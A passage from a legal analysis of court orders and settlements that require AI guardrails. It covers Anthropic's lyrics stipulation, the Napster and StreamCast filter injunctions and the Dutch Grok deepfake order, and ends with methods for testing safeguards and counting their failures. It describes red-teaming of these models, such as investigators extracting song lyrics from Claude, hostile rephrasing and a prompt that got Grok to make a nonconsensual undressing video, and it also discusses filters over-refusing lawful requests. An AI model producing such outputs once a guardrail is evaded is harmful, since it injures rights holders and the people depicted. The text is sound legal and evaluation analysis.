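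They also could not rely on anything Anthropic told them during the negotiations. The stipulation replaces all earlier agreements and understandings on its subject, so a fuller description of the guardrails from those talks would not bind Anthropic as a separate promise.

### Whether the wording meets Rule 65(d)

Rule 65(d) requires an injunction to spell out its terms in reasonable detail. People who face punishment for disobeying an order should be able to learn what it requires without consulting another document.

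Anthropic could argue that the rule does not apply, because Judge Lee never granted an injunction and denied that part of the publishers' motion as moot. Pillsbury nevertheless called the result a "partial injunction", which fairly describes its effect. The document sets out what a party must do, a judge signed it with the words "it is so ordered", and courts generally give more weight to an order's effect than to its label.

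If the rule does apply, the central duty fits it badly. "Already implemented Guardrails" refers to something outside the order, the state of Anthropic's systems on a particular day. The Supreme Court dealt with a comparable problem in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967). A judge had ordered a dockworkers' union to comply with an arbitrator's award and later held the union in contempt. The Court reversed because the order did not specify what the union had to do or stop doing. A lawyer for Anthropic could make a similar argument about "consistent" and "efficacy".

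There are good replies to this objection. Anthropic knows what its guardrails were in January 2025, so it had fairer warning than the union did, and it helped write the order's wording. If it removed every lyrics filter tomorrow, a judge could see without a baseline that it had stopped maintaining them. The duties to investigate a notice and answer it in writing are also specific enough, except for their timing. The order is therefore probably enforceable if Anthropic abandons its guardrails or ignores a complaint. It would be much harder to enforce if Anthropic let the guardrails gradually get worse, which seems the more likely way for them to fail.

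### Guardrails as evidence of knowledge

The stipulation is not an admission of "liability, fault, or wrongdoing", and neither is anything the parties do or say in connection with it. The publishers therefore cannot argue that Anthropic conceded infringement by promising to prevent it. But they could still use the guardrails Anthropic had built before making the promise, and they did so within four months.

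In March 2025 Judge Lee dismissed the publishers' claim of contributory infringement, which means knowingly helping someone else infringe. The publishers filed a new complaint in April with a longer account of the guardrails. They alleged that Anthropic had adopted limited guardrails before the lawsuit because it had detected specific cases of infringement, and that it had collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, including lyrics, to improve the guardrails. They also alleged that Anthropic learned of a user's prompt each time the prompt triggered a guardrail, and that it studied how users got around the guardrails and when the guardrails failed.

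Judge Lee let the claim go ahead on 6 October. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) concludes from these allegations that Anthropic "had actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement" by Claude's users. According to the music trade publication Complete Music Update, she ruled that the company's safety features "prove" it knew. This overstates the decision, because a judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true at this stage of a case. Anthropic called the allegations "not true", and Lee wrote that its version of the facts could come up again later.

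Even so, the ruling changed the legal significance of the notice procedure. Under the law she applied, a company could be liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available on its system, could "take simple measures" to prevent further damage, and kept providing access anyway. A notice from the publishers naming a song would give Anthropic that knowledge, and an existing lyrics filter would suggest that a simple measure was available. The stipulation allows Anthropic to refuse to act, but refusing in writing would have increased its legal risk.

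### The publishers drop two claims

That danger receded in March 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* for an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. According to PYMNTS, a payments and commerce news site, a service is now liable for its users' infringement only if it was designed specifically to facilitate piracy or intended to encourage it, so knowing that some customers infringe is no longer enough.

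On 20 April the publishers withdrew their claims of contributory infringement and vicarious infringement (profiting from infringement that one could have stopped). Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026) dismisses both claims with prejudice, so the publishers cannot bring them again. Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues as publishers streamline Anthropic claims* (2026) names *Cox* as the likely reason. *Cox* explains the withdrawal of the vicarious claim less well, because that claim depends on control and profit, not on knowledge. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026) reports that the media company Advance Local Media and its fellow plaintiffs made the same choice, and predicts that most such claims against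 AI companies will disappear.

The October 2025 ruling about knowledge therefore no longer supports any pending claim about Claude's users in the first lyrics case. Its reasoning could still help plaintiffs in areas of law where a company's knowledge of a danger counts against it, such as negligence.

### From knowledge to control

The publishers' remaining claim about outputs is that Anthropic itself infringes when Claude reproduces a lyric. In March 2026 they asked Judge Lee to decide this without a trial. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) states that Claude produced exact or nearly exact copies of the lyrics to all 499 songs in the case when the publishers' investigators asked for them directly, and that it also produced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct prompts. It adds that a linguistics expert compared the outputs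 with the originals and confirmed the overlap. The publishers contrast this with two 2025 cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges accepted that training on books was fair use. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) summarises their argument that the plaintiffs in those cases had shown no infringing output.

Anthropic filed its own motion in April. The company argues that training on the lyrics was fair use, and that any direct infringer is the person who types the prompt. It also says that many of the outputs in question came from prompts by the publishers' own agents. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic also relies on its guardrails against reproducing lyrics, which it says it has long used and later strengthened.

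The publishers answered in August that the guardrails help their side. American courts require "volitional conduct" for direct infringement, which means roughly that the defendant itself must have caused the copying. A company that runs an automatic system for its users may not meet that test. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports the publishers' argument that guardrails show Anthropic's control over Claude's output, and therefore its volition. *Cox* does not help Anthropic against this argument, because that case was about liability for what other people do.

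The argument seems weaker than the one about knowledge. A filter shows that Anthropic can block some outputs, but it doesn't show that Anthropic chose to produce the ones that got through. The publishers also have more direct evidence of control, since Anthropic selected the training data, trained the model and runs it on its own service. Their March motion relies mainly on such facts.

The publishers have also changed their account of the timing. In 2025 they argued that Anthropic had guardrails before the lawsuit, and that this suggested it knew about the infringement. In 2026 they criticise its "after-the-fact adoption" of copyright guardrails, and PayAuthors reports their claim that Anthropic added these only after they sued. The two accounts may be compatible if the early guardrails were limited and the copyright guardrails came later. From Anthropic's point of view, however, the plaintiffs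 have used both early and late guardrails against it.

### The incentive problem

A company that expects this treatment has a reason to do less, and especially to keep fewer records about its guardrails. It learns little from a filter that blocks requests without logging them, while logs of blocked prompts and known failures are evidence that a plaintiff can obtain in discovery. The publishers' allegations about knowledge concerned records of this kind. Yet Anthropic would need the same records to investigate a notice under the stipulation, and an outsider would need them to verify whether the guardrails had become less effective.

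Public statements carry a similar risk. The publishers' March motion cites testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, against the company. He was explaining why safeguards are right when he testified that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because doing so is illegal.

The problem is smaller than it first appears, partly because a company with no guardrails would probably be worse off. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court treated two file-sharing companies' failure to develop filters as one sign that they intended to profit from piracy, though it added that this would not be enough alone. This matters because *Cox* now requires intent. Deliberately avoiding records is also risky, because courts often treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Guardrails also help defendants. They helped Anthropic settle half of the injunction motion on easy terms, and it now cites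 them in its defence.

The law of evidence gives some protection too. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove that the defendant was at fault. But the rule does not cover safeguards that existed before the injury. A judge may also admit a later repair for another purpose, such as proving control when the defendant disputes it, and the publishers use the guardrails to prove control.

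There is also no sign that Anthropic weakened its guardrails in response to the October 2025 ruling, and it says it strengthened them. The stipulation may have played a small part, because it was already in force and legally barred Anthropic from dismantling the guardrails. Companies that have made no such promise are free to respond to the case by weakening theirs. A legislature or a court could make that less tempting by providing that records kept under an interim order are evidence only of compliance with that order. The no-admission clause does not go that far. It prevents the publishers from treating Anthropic's written answers as a confession, but it does not clearly stop them from using the facts those answers contain.

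### The hearings of October 2026

Judge Lee heard both motions on Wednesday 21 October 2026 and did not rule that day. The publishers' lawyer said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months, which he thought could crowd the market for human songwriting. The judge asked the publishers to explain how Claude's ability to write lyrics threatens demand for their own songs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to Anthropic's defence and unsure how to "slice and dice" the case.

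Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* describes a Friday hearing at which she was less patient. She called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she had an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute. The different weekdays suggest a second hearing, probably later in October, although other coverage mentions only the first. No ruling on the two motions had appeared by early December 2026.

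The judge's difficulty with categories matters for the stipulation. Claude can reproduce a whole lyric, quote a few lines, mix several songs together or write new words in a familiar style. The notice procedure covers copies "in whole or in part" and derivative works, but the parties have never agreed which outputs count as derivative. If a mash-up can be fair use, the publishers could send a notice about a lawful output, and Anthropic could reasonably refuse to block it. After three years of litigation, the judge still lacked a clear list of the outputs in dispute, and she would need at least a rough one to decide whether a guardrail had failed.

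### No public sign of a notice

No notice under the stipulation, and no motion to enforce it, had come to public attention by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about whether the guardrails work, because a notice is a letter between lawyers that the order does not require anyone to file with the court. The publishers could have sent several notices, and Anthropic could have fixed each problem or refused, without the public learning of it.

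It is still somewhat surprising that no dispute has reached the judge, because the publishers say the problem continues. In January 2026 they filed a second lawsuit against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs, seeking over $3 billion, mainly for the alleged copying of lyrics from pirate libraries. They also allege that Claude "continues to generate responses reproducing those lyrics." The notice procedure covers all of their songs, so they could have used it. Anthropic replied that the complaint "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output" (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*, 2026). In November Judge Lee dismissed claims in the second lawsuit but allowed the publishers to amend them (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the claims about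 torrenting and training, so those presumably continue.

The guardrails may now work well enough that the publishers have few failures to report. But the publishers also have a reason not to report the failures they find. Their investigators have tested Claude, and in December 2025 the publishers were resisting Anthropic's demand for the prompts and results, according to Law360. A notice would have to disclose some of that material and would help Anthropic fix the failure. A plaintiff seeking damages for infringing outputs may prefer to keep its examples for trial.

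## How courts decide whether a safeguard is good enough

If the publishers ever complain to Judge Lee that a guardrail failed, she will have to decide how well it needed to work. An efficacy standard is the level of performance an order requires of a guardrail. The lyrics stipulation sets that level only by comparison with Anthropic's past performance. Judges in three other cases chose stricter standards. Two came from the music piracy disputes of the 2000s, when American courts ordered companies to filter what millions of people did with a product that also had lawful uses. The third is the Dutch case about Grok.

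### Napster and zero tolerance

Napster let people copy songs from one another's computers and ran a central index of those songs. It could make a song impossible to find by removing it from the index, and from March 2001 a preliminary injunction required it to do so. Judge Robert Beezer set out the terms in the appeals court's opinion in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2002). The record companies had to name each song and its artist, certify that they owned it, and identify at least one indexed file containing it. Napster then had to search the index continually and block every file containing that song.

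Napster's first filter checked file names. Napster (2001) reported to the court that the filter blocked about 87,000 pairs of artist and title between 16 March and 2 April. Files with misspelt names still got through, and the record companies accused Napster of "almost willful disobedience". The judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, demanded regular reports, held several compliance hearings and appointed a technical adviser. Napster eventually switched to audio fingerprinting, which recognises a recording by its sound rather than its file name. It turned off file transfers on 2 July while it installed and debugged the new system.

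At a closed hearing on 11 July, Napster asked to resume service and told Patel that its new filter was more than 99% effective against the songs on the record companies' lists. Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* puts the figure at 99.4% and reports that music industry monitors had found only 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files, which Napster's lawyer, Steven Cohen, called an error rate of 0.02%. The 99.4% seems to be the share of forbidden files that the filter caught, and the 0.02% the share of all files on the system that were forbidden and got through.

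Patel kept the service shut, saying, "The standard is, to get it down to zero." She agreed with Russell Frackman, the record companies' lawyer, who had argued that even one unblocked song could reach millions of people. His argument was serious because every download on the network creates another copy to share. Cohen replied that, according to Napster's engineers, no filter would ever reach zero because the people who build it are not perfect. CBS News' *Napster Still Offline* quotes Frackman's summary of the ruling, that "it's not enough to say we're trying and it can't be done."

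The appeals court suspended the shutdown order later that month, but Napster stayed offline. In March 2002 the court upheld the order but read it less strictly than Patel's words suggested. Zero tolerance applied only to songs that the record companies had properly listed, so Napster did not have to find every copyrighted recording by itself. For the listed songs, Beezer wrote that Napster had to do "everything feasible".

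Doing everything feasible is a softer standard than "zero". If Napster had installed the best filter in existence and kept its lists current, but one listed song still got through, it would have done everything feasible without reaching zero. Patel's remarks left the same doubt, because she also said that the filter was not good enough "until every effort has been made". The appeals court did not have to choose between effort and result, because Patel had found that Napster could still improve the filter. Even the strictest efficacy standard therefore leaves some room for argument about whether full effort is enough.

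Napster also argued that its duty was too vague to satisfy Rule 65(d). The court rejected that argument because the order told Napster to search its index for named songs, which it could do. The court also approved Judge Patel's requirement of the new kind of filter, because a judge may change a preliminary injunction when new facts emerge, such as the failure of the name filter.

### StreamCast and the best available filter

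StreamCast distributed Morpheus, a file-sharing program it had marketed to Napster's users while Napster was in legal trouble. It was a defendant in the 2005 Supreme Court case *MGM v. Grokster*, and by 2006 it was the only defendant left. Judge Stephen Wilson found it liable that year for encouraging its users to infringe copyright, so his order of October 2007 was a permanent injunction. The order is still useful for interim orders because Wilson examined imperfect filters in much more detail than the judges in the Napster case had.

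The record companies and film studios wanted Morpheus shut down until StreamCast could "exhaustively" prevent infringement. Wilson (2007), in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, refused because the evidence showed that no filter could do this on such a network. Even Audible Magic, which sold fingerprinting technology, claimed to block only "well over 99%" of unauthorised files. An order to install a perfect filter would have amounted to a ban on Morpheus, and in Wilson's view a copyright owner generally has no right to ban a product with substantial lawful uses. He also doubted that a shutdown would work, because people who already had the program could keep sharing files without StreamCast, and a closed company could not persuade them to install a filtered version.

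Wilson instead required "the most effective means available" to reduce infringement, while preserving lawful uses as far as feasible. StreamCast had to put a filter in all future versions of Morpheus and take steps to move existing users onto them. StreamCast's duty to block a particular work began only when the owner gave notice, as in Napster's case. Loeb & Loeb's *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2007) lists what a notice had to contain: the artist and title, a certificate of ownership, and some evidence that the work was available on the network.

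StreamCast's figures show why the upgrades mattered. The company claimed that by January 2007 its filter blocked 92.5% of copyrighted audio and video files, but only about a third of download sessions came from versions of Morpheus that had the filter. If the older versions blocked nothing and people used the old and new versions in the same way, StreamCast was stopping roughly 31% of infringing downloads.

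The average also obscured the filter's failure to block current hits. In December 2006, after the filter's release, the plaintiffs' investigator could still download every song in the Billboard Top 40. StreamCast had copied its list of artists from the website of the record companies' trade association, and later found that the site listed only artists with gold or platinum records. The newest hits, which people presumably wanted most, could therefore be missing. StreamCast then added the Top 40 artists.

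A duty to use the best filter leads to arguments about which filter is best. StreamCast relied partly on file hashes, numbers calculated from a file's exact contents. Wilson explained their weakness with a recording of "What a Wonderful World". Cutting one second from the song changes the file's hash, so the filter no longer recognises it. Fingerprinting compares the sound itself, so the shortened copy would still match. The plaintiffs wanted StreamCast to use both methods, but StreamCast called commercial fingerprinting "cost-prohibitive". Wilson's tentative view was that cost mattered only "at the fringes", for example if two filters worked equally well and one was far more expensive.

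Judge Wilson left the choice of filter to a special master, an outside expert who assists a judge with part of a case. The special master would investigate the available filters, help the judge identify the most effective one, consider its cost and its effect on lawful uses, and then help supervise the injunction. Wilson also kept the power to change the order as technology improved. If a filter became 100% effective, he could consider requiring it.

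This flexibility would suit AI guardrails, which developers revise constantly, but the process is slow. Six years after the suit began, and a year after StreamCast lost on liability, nobody had decided which filter it should install. *Grokster Case Lumbers On; Judge To Issue Permanent Injunction*, a commentary from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, criticized "yet more legal process" and questioned whether the injunction would matter in practice, given StreamCast's finances.

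The two piracy cases also match two ways of releasing a model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is in Napster's position, because every answer passes through a system it controls. A company that has published a model's weights is closer to StreamCast's position, because it can build better guardrails into the next release, but people can keep using the old one.

### Grok and doubt about the safeguards

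Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit pictures on the platform with Grok. Many used it to undress people in pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Offlimits, a Dutch centre that combats online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and X on 4 February 2026 demanding that they stop. It received no reply and took them to court that month. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026) reports that Offlimits thought regulators were moving too slowly, and calls the resulting order the first binding European injunction against an AI image generator over such content.

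According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* (2026), the companies said that they, like the claimants, wanted to prevent sexual images of children and undressed images of people who had not consented. The parties disagreed about whether the companies were doing enough, and whether the court should order them to do what they said they were already doing.

The companies said that xAI had strengthened its safeguards for minors on 4 January, including input filters that reject certain kinds of request. By 20 January it had placed a worldwide restriction on creating images of real people in revealing clothing. X had also limited image generation through Grok's account on the platform to paying subscribers, so that nobody could do it anonymously. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted either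 kind of abuse.

The two sides met on 9 March, three days before the hearing. Later that day, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing. Grok produced one without checking whether the man had consented. Offlimits also submitted images of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14. One was clearly sexualised but not explicitly nude, and her age was uncertain. The judge, E.A. Messer, did not decide whether that image was illegal, but found that it left doubt about the safeguards for minors as well.

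One video was enough to refute the companies' claim that Grok did not permit such images at all. It would not have refuted a claim that the guardrail rarely failed, because a single example is almost no evidence of how often a guardrail fails.

The companies' defence had other weaknesses. They told the court that Grok could not generate sexual images of children, but also that a 100% guarantee of compliance was technically impossible. Their January measures covered Grok on X and on its website but apparently not the standalone app. They said that Grok on X had refused Offlimits' prompts when they repeated them, but the judge considered this insufficient. A later refusal is weak evidence in any case, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. The companies also admitted that they had not tested prompts mentioning children's ages, because doing so is illegal. That may be a good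 reason not to test them, but it left the companies with little basis for saying that the safeguard always worked.

The companies had one fair complaint, which was that Offlimits did not send its examples until 11 March, the day before the hearing. At the meeting, they had asked which account, tool and prompts Offlimits had used in its earlier tests so that they could investigate. With more time, xAI might have found and fixed the failure, although a fix would hardly have justified the statement that nothing was wrong.

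Judge Messer concluded that the companies had not shown their measures to be effective, and that Offlimits had shown at least "justified doubts" about them. The English translation also uses "reasonable doubt", which may mislead readers who know the term from criminal trials, where doubt protects the defendant. The Dutch original, Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), uses *gerede twijfel*. In this case the doubt counted against the companies, which had to dispel it.

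They also argued that users make the images and Grok is only a tool they use. Anthropic makes a similar argument about people who ask Claude for lyrics. The judge replied that a court can impose a ban without first deciding whether the company is liable for each image. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it was the right party to prevent the abuse.

### What the Dutch order prohibits

The court used the test of doubt to decide whether to intervene, but the bans it imposed are much stricter than that test. xAI may not generate or distribute sexual images with a function that wholly or partly undresses people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also may not produce, distribute, offer, publicly display or possess in the Netherlands images that count as child pornography under Dutch law. X's Irish company, which runs the platform in Europe, may not offer Grok on X while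 Grok breaches either ban. The American company X Corp. may not do so while Grok breaches the ban on undressing people. Each company must confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied and explain how, and each risks a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

The order allows no margin for occasional failures, although the companies had said no one could guarantee there would be none. Judge Messer reasoned that if the companies had made such images impossible, as they claimed, they would never have to pay. On its face, the order is stricter than the Napster order, because Offlimits does not have to list the people it wants protected and the text makes no exception for what is technically infeasible.

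The drafting is careless in places. The clause requiring X Corp. to confirm its compliance refers to xAI's penalty instead of the ban on X Corp., and the clause for the Irish company has a similar error. Both errors are also in the Dutch original. The intended meaning is obvious, but those clauses carry a penalty, and a company could use the errors to argue against paying it.

The order's reach is also disputed. Its text covers only people living in the Netherlands. Offlimits had asked the court to ban the undressing of anyone in a picture without consent, and "in any event" of people living in the Netherlands, but the judge granted only the narrower ban. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order applies worldwide, since Grok does not check where the people in a picture live, but this overstates the text.

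Offlimits' reading is the more convincing prediction of what xAI would have to do. The ban depends on where the person in the picture lives, so a user in Texas who uses Grok to undress a photo of an Amsterdam resident causes a breach. Blocking Dutch users would not prevent that, and xAI cannot tell from a photograph where a person lives. Brandstätter (2026), in *X's Grok ordered to halt non-consensual 'nudified' images involving Dutch residents*, reports Offlimits' argument that xAI would therefore have to remove the function everywhere. A regional block could do more to satisfy the ban on child sexual abuse images, because that ban covers conduct in the Netherlands. Judge Messer held that a Dutch court could not rule on the distribution abroad of images of fictional people.

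No appeal or dispute over compliance had become public by early December 2026. Golunova (2026) does not mention an appeal in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, a summary of the ruling for a European legal journal. The lack of a public dispute does not show that xAI complied, because its written confirmation goes to Offlimits and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

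Other authorities are still dealing with the same problem. In July, British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*. A European Union ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December, while the European Commission's investigation of X and Grok, which began in January, remained open. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed the new ban or just better enforcement of existing law.

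### Anthropic and the duty not to get worse

The lyrics stipulation forbids Anthropic to weaken its guardrails materially, whether or not they were good enough to begin with.

StreamCast built its filter only after losing on liability, insisted that the law did not require one, and expressly reserved the right to stop distributing it. An order to keep the filter at least as effective as before would have removed that threat immediately, without a special master or a debate about fingerprinting. But an order made in December 2006 would have required only that StreamCast maintain a filter that let through the whole Top 40.

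The standard also becomes unclear when users adapt. Napster did not weaken its name filter in the spring of 2001, but the filter could stop fewer songs as people learned to misspell the titles. A judge applying a no-worse duty would have to decide whether it covers the filter's method or its results. The lyrics stipulation leaves the same question open for new models.

A weak standard is easier to defend early in a case. As Wilson noted, a preliminary injunction usually preserves the existing situation until trial, as does a duty not to make a safeguard worse. Courts had stronger grounds for the stricter orders. They had found that Napster would probably lose at trial, and StreamCast had already lost. In Amsterdam the companies agreed that they should prevent the images. Anthropic disputes that it has infringed anything, and when it made its promise, no judge had found that it probably had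 infringed.

### A guardrail that works 99.4% of the time

Applying the standards to the same guardrail shows most clearly how they differ. Suppose a company's guardrail stops 99.4% of forbidden requests, the same rate at which Napster's filter reportedly blocked listed songs, and a competitor sells one that stops 99.8%.

| Standard | Is 99.4% enough? | What the parties would dispute |
|---|---|---|
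| Zero tolerance | No | Whether the company must reach zero or only do everything feasible |
| Best available means | Not if the better guardrail is suitable and available | Whether the 99.8% is accurate, and what the change would cost the company and its lawful users |
| No real doubt about effectiveness | It depends on the evidence and on what the company has claimed | Whether a fresh failure is genuine, and how well the company tested |
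| No worse than before | Yes, if the guardrail was no better at the start | What the starting level was |

Zero tolerance makes a breach easier to prove, because one forbidden output can be enough. But the standard may be impossible for a chatbot to meet. A language model's output is partly random, and users can rephrase a request as often as they like, so even a very good guardrail will sometimes fail if enough people test it. The only reliable way to comply may be to remove the function that produces the forbidden output.

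Zero tolerance disrupts some products more than others. xAI could stop Grok from editing photographs of people and still sell the chatbot. Napster had little to offer without file transfers, and its service never recovered from losing them. Song lyrics are harder still, because Claude reproduces them with the same abilities it uses to write anything else, so Anthropic has no separate lyrics function to switch off. Zero tolerance therefore makes most sense when the company can separate the dangerous function from the rest of the product and few people have a lawful use for it.

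A best-available standard does not demand the impossible, but someone has to compare the alternatives. In the StreamCast case, the plaintiffs submitted download tests from five different months and a computer science professor's criticism of StreamCast's filter. StreamCast responded with a statistical analysis and its own tests comparing its filter with those of two competitors. Wilson did not decide whose tests were better and left the technical questions to the special master, a process too slow for a plaintiff who needs protection within days.

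The Amsterdam test is far quicker. Offlimits requested the hearing on 19 February and obtained its order five weeks later, based largely on a few images and the companies' own contradictions. The test's drawback is that almost any guardrail fails eventually, so a persistent plaintiff can nearly always produce an example of failure. If one example were always enough, a company with an excellent guardrail would lose as easily as a company with a poor one. Judge Messer did not rule that one example is always enough; the video mattered because it contradicted a categorical denial. A company that admitted to occasional failures and could document their rarity would have had a better answer.

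Doubt therefore seems a reasonable test for whether an order is needed, provided the judge also looks at the company's own testing, but it is a poor guide to what the order should require. Wilson's standard suits most AI products better for that purpose, perhaps with a stricter rule for any function the company can switch off. A no-worse duty can protect the plaintiff while the court works out the details.

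### The cost of blocking lawful requests

A company can usually catch more forbidden material by making its filter less selective, but the filter will then block more lawful material too. When Napster began screening for 135,000 songs in March 2001, the average number of songs each user shared fell from 172 to 71, according to research reported in Internet News' *Napster Use Plummets* (2001). Most of the missing files were probably those the injunction was meant to stop. Some may have been lawful recordings with similar names, but the research includes no separate count of them.

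Napster (2001) told the court that it was trying to exclude the listed works while permitting lawful uses. Patel's shutdown order suspended that effort by stopping every transfer, including transfers of songs that musicians wanted people to copy. The appeals court upheld the order without separately weighing the loss of lawful transfers.

Wilson's standard itself took lawful uses into account. StreamCast's crude filter for films and television blocked any file without copy protection that was larger than 100 megabytes or known to run longer than 15 minutes, a limit StreamCast later cut to 10 minutes. Such a rule cannot distinguish a pirated film from one whose maker gives it away. The studios proposed an even lower size limit of 40 megabytes for works that fingerprinting did not yet cover. Wilson accepted that Morpheus might lose some useful functions, but thought the loss to society would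 be minimal compared with the infringement that would otherwise occur.

That reasoning depended on the fact that Morpheus's users overwhelmingly infringed copyright, whereas most people use a general chatbot lawfully. Suppose one request in 10,000 seeks a forbidden output, and a filter wrongly refuses 1% of lawful requests. The filter will refuse about 100 lawful requests for every forbidden one it could catch. That might be acceptable if the forbidden output could cause a death, but it would be hard to justify for a song lyric.

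The Amsterdam judgment does not discuss lawful images. Its ban on undressing people exempts anyone who has expressly consented, so in principle Grok could still generate such pictures. But Grok had no way to check consent, so xAI would have to build one or refuse consenting adults too. The court recorded no objection from xAI. The company would have struggled to press one after telling the court that it already had strict limits on images of real people in revealing clothing and that it shared Offlimits' aims. It raised consensual images only later, when it challenged Minnesota's law.

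Anthropic's stipulation protects only the publishers' interests. If Claude wrongly refuses to discuss a poem that is out of copyright, the order doesn't require Anthropic to correct the mistake, and it allows a correction only if the change doesn't materially weaken the guardrails against protected lyrics. The publishers have no reason to complain about excessive refusals, and the users who receive them aren't parties to the case.

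## How to test a safeguard and count its failures

All of these standards depend on a measured number. Napster could claim both a 99.4% success rate and a 0.02% error rate for one filter because the two figures had different denominators, so a tester has to decide what to count before running anything. The tester then defines the forbidden output, fixes the set of requests, chooses between ordinary and hostile users, runs the requests, grades the answers, and states the uncertainty, in that order. The tester repeats these steps for each new version of the model.

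The publishers and Anthropic have disputed most of these steps in the lyrics case. Many of the disputes went to Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who handles arguments about evidence in the case.

### Defining a failure

When asked for a song's lyrics, Claude can invent words and present them as the real ones. The parties disagreed about how to count these "hallucinated" lyrics. To get around this, van Keulen told the publishers in December 2025 to give separate totals for positive results, disputed results, requests the guardrail had stopped, and other harmless answers, according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026).

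Testers could report the failure rate both with and without disputed outputs. Suppose 1,000 requests produce 10 clear copies and 30 disputed outputs. The failure rate is 1% if none of the disputed outputs count and 4% if they all do. Reporting both figures leaves the judge to decide the legal question of which disputed outputs count, and the judge can do so later without ordering a new test.

It also helps to define a failure in writing before testing begins. An order might count any run of 50 consecutive words that matches the original lyrics. That rule would miss a short chorus, but two graders would apply it the same way. Without such a rule, the parties can argue for years, as they have over Claude's outputs.

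### Choosing the requests

The choice of which requests count as relevant can change the failure rate a hundredfold. For one calculation in 2025, Anthropic assumed that 0.006% of Claude's records were requests for song lyrics. The publishers said in their complaint that "literally millions" of records contained the word "lyric". Both could be right, since people also ask Claude to write new songs or explain old ones. In a dataset of 500 million records, 0.006% would be 30,000 requests. If 3 million records contained the word and Claude had given out 300 protected lyrics, the failure rate would be 1% of the requests for lyrics but only 0.01% of the records containing the word.

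The tester should also fix the list of prompts before seeing any answers. Otherwise, they could guarantee a failure by adding prompts until one works, or hide failures by dropping the awkward ones. The list also has to cover the songs people want. StreamCast's filter performed respectably on average even though it missed the whole Top 40.

### Ordinary users and hostile ones

Testers can measure how much forbidden material a product gives out in daily use by making requests as an ordinary user would, asking in plain words and usually giving up after a refusal. To measure how much effort it takes to get any of that material, they can act as a hostile user who rephrases the request, disguises its purpose and tries again.

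The publishers rely on two kinds of evidence that the guardrails were ineffective, as van Keulen noted in a ruling quoted in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). One is Anthropic's records of users' prompts and Claude's answers. The other is that the publishers' investigators got the lyrics to all 499 songs in the case by asking for them directly.

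Anthropic answers that the plaintiffs' agents prompted many of the outputs, so these outputs show little about its customers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) agrees that evidence from real users may carry more weight, and notes that an English court drew the same distinction in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Concord Music Group and the other publishers reply that a company infringes copyright by delivering a copy, whether to an investigator or to a customer.

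If the publishers are right about the law, one output per song is enough to establish liability, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, because 499 successes could have taken 499 attempts or many thousands. Suppose a guardrail blocks 91% of attempts, and an investigator may try each song up to 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the guardrail blocks all 100 attempts for a given song is about 0.008%, and the investigator has a 96% chance of collecting all 499 lyrics. The result would look like total failure, even though the guardrail blocked about nine in ten attempts.

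For lyrics, testing ordinary use seems more important than testing deliberate attempts to get around the safeguard. Anthropic argues that lyrics are already free online, and a person who tricks Claude into reciting a song probably does the publishers little harm. Deliberate attempts matter more when an output could help someone hurt other people, because one persistent user may be enough to cause that harm.

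### The missing denominator

By May 2025 the publishers had handed over about 4,659 records of prompts and answers, all of which they relied on. Anthropic wanted the rest, and argued that the successes would mean little if they had required "hundreds of unsuccessful attempts". Van Keulen refused at first, because prompts written for a lawsuit reveal how the lawyers think, and American courts protect such material as attorney work product.

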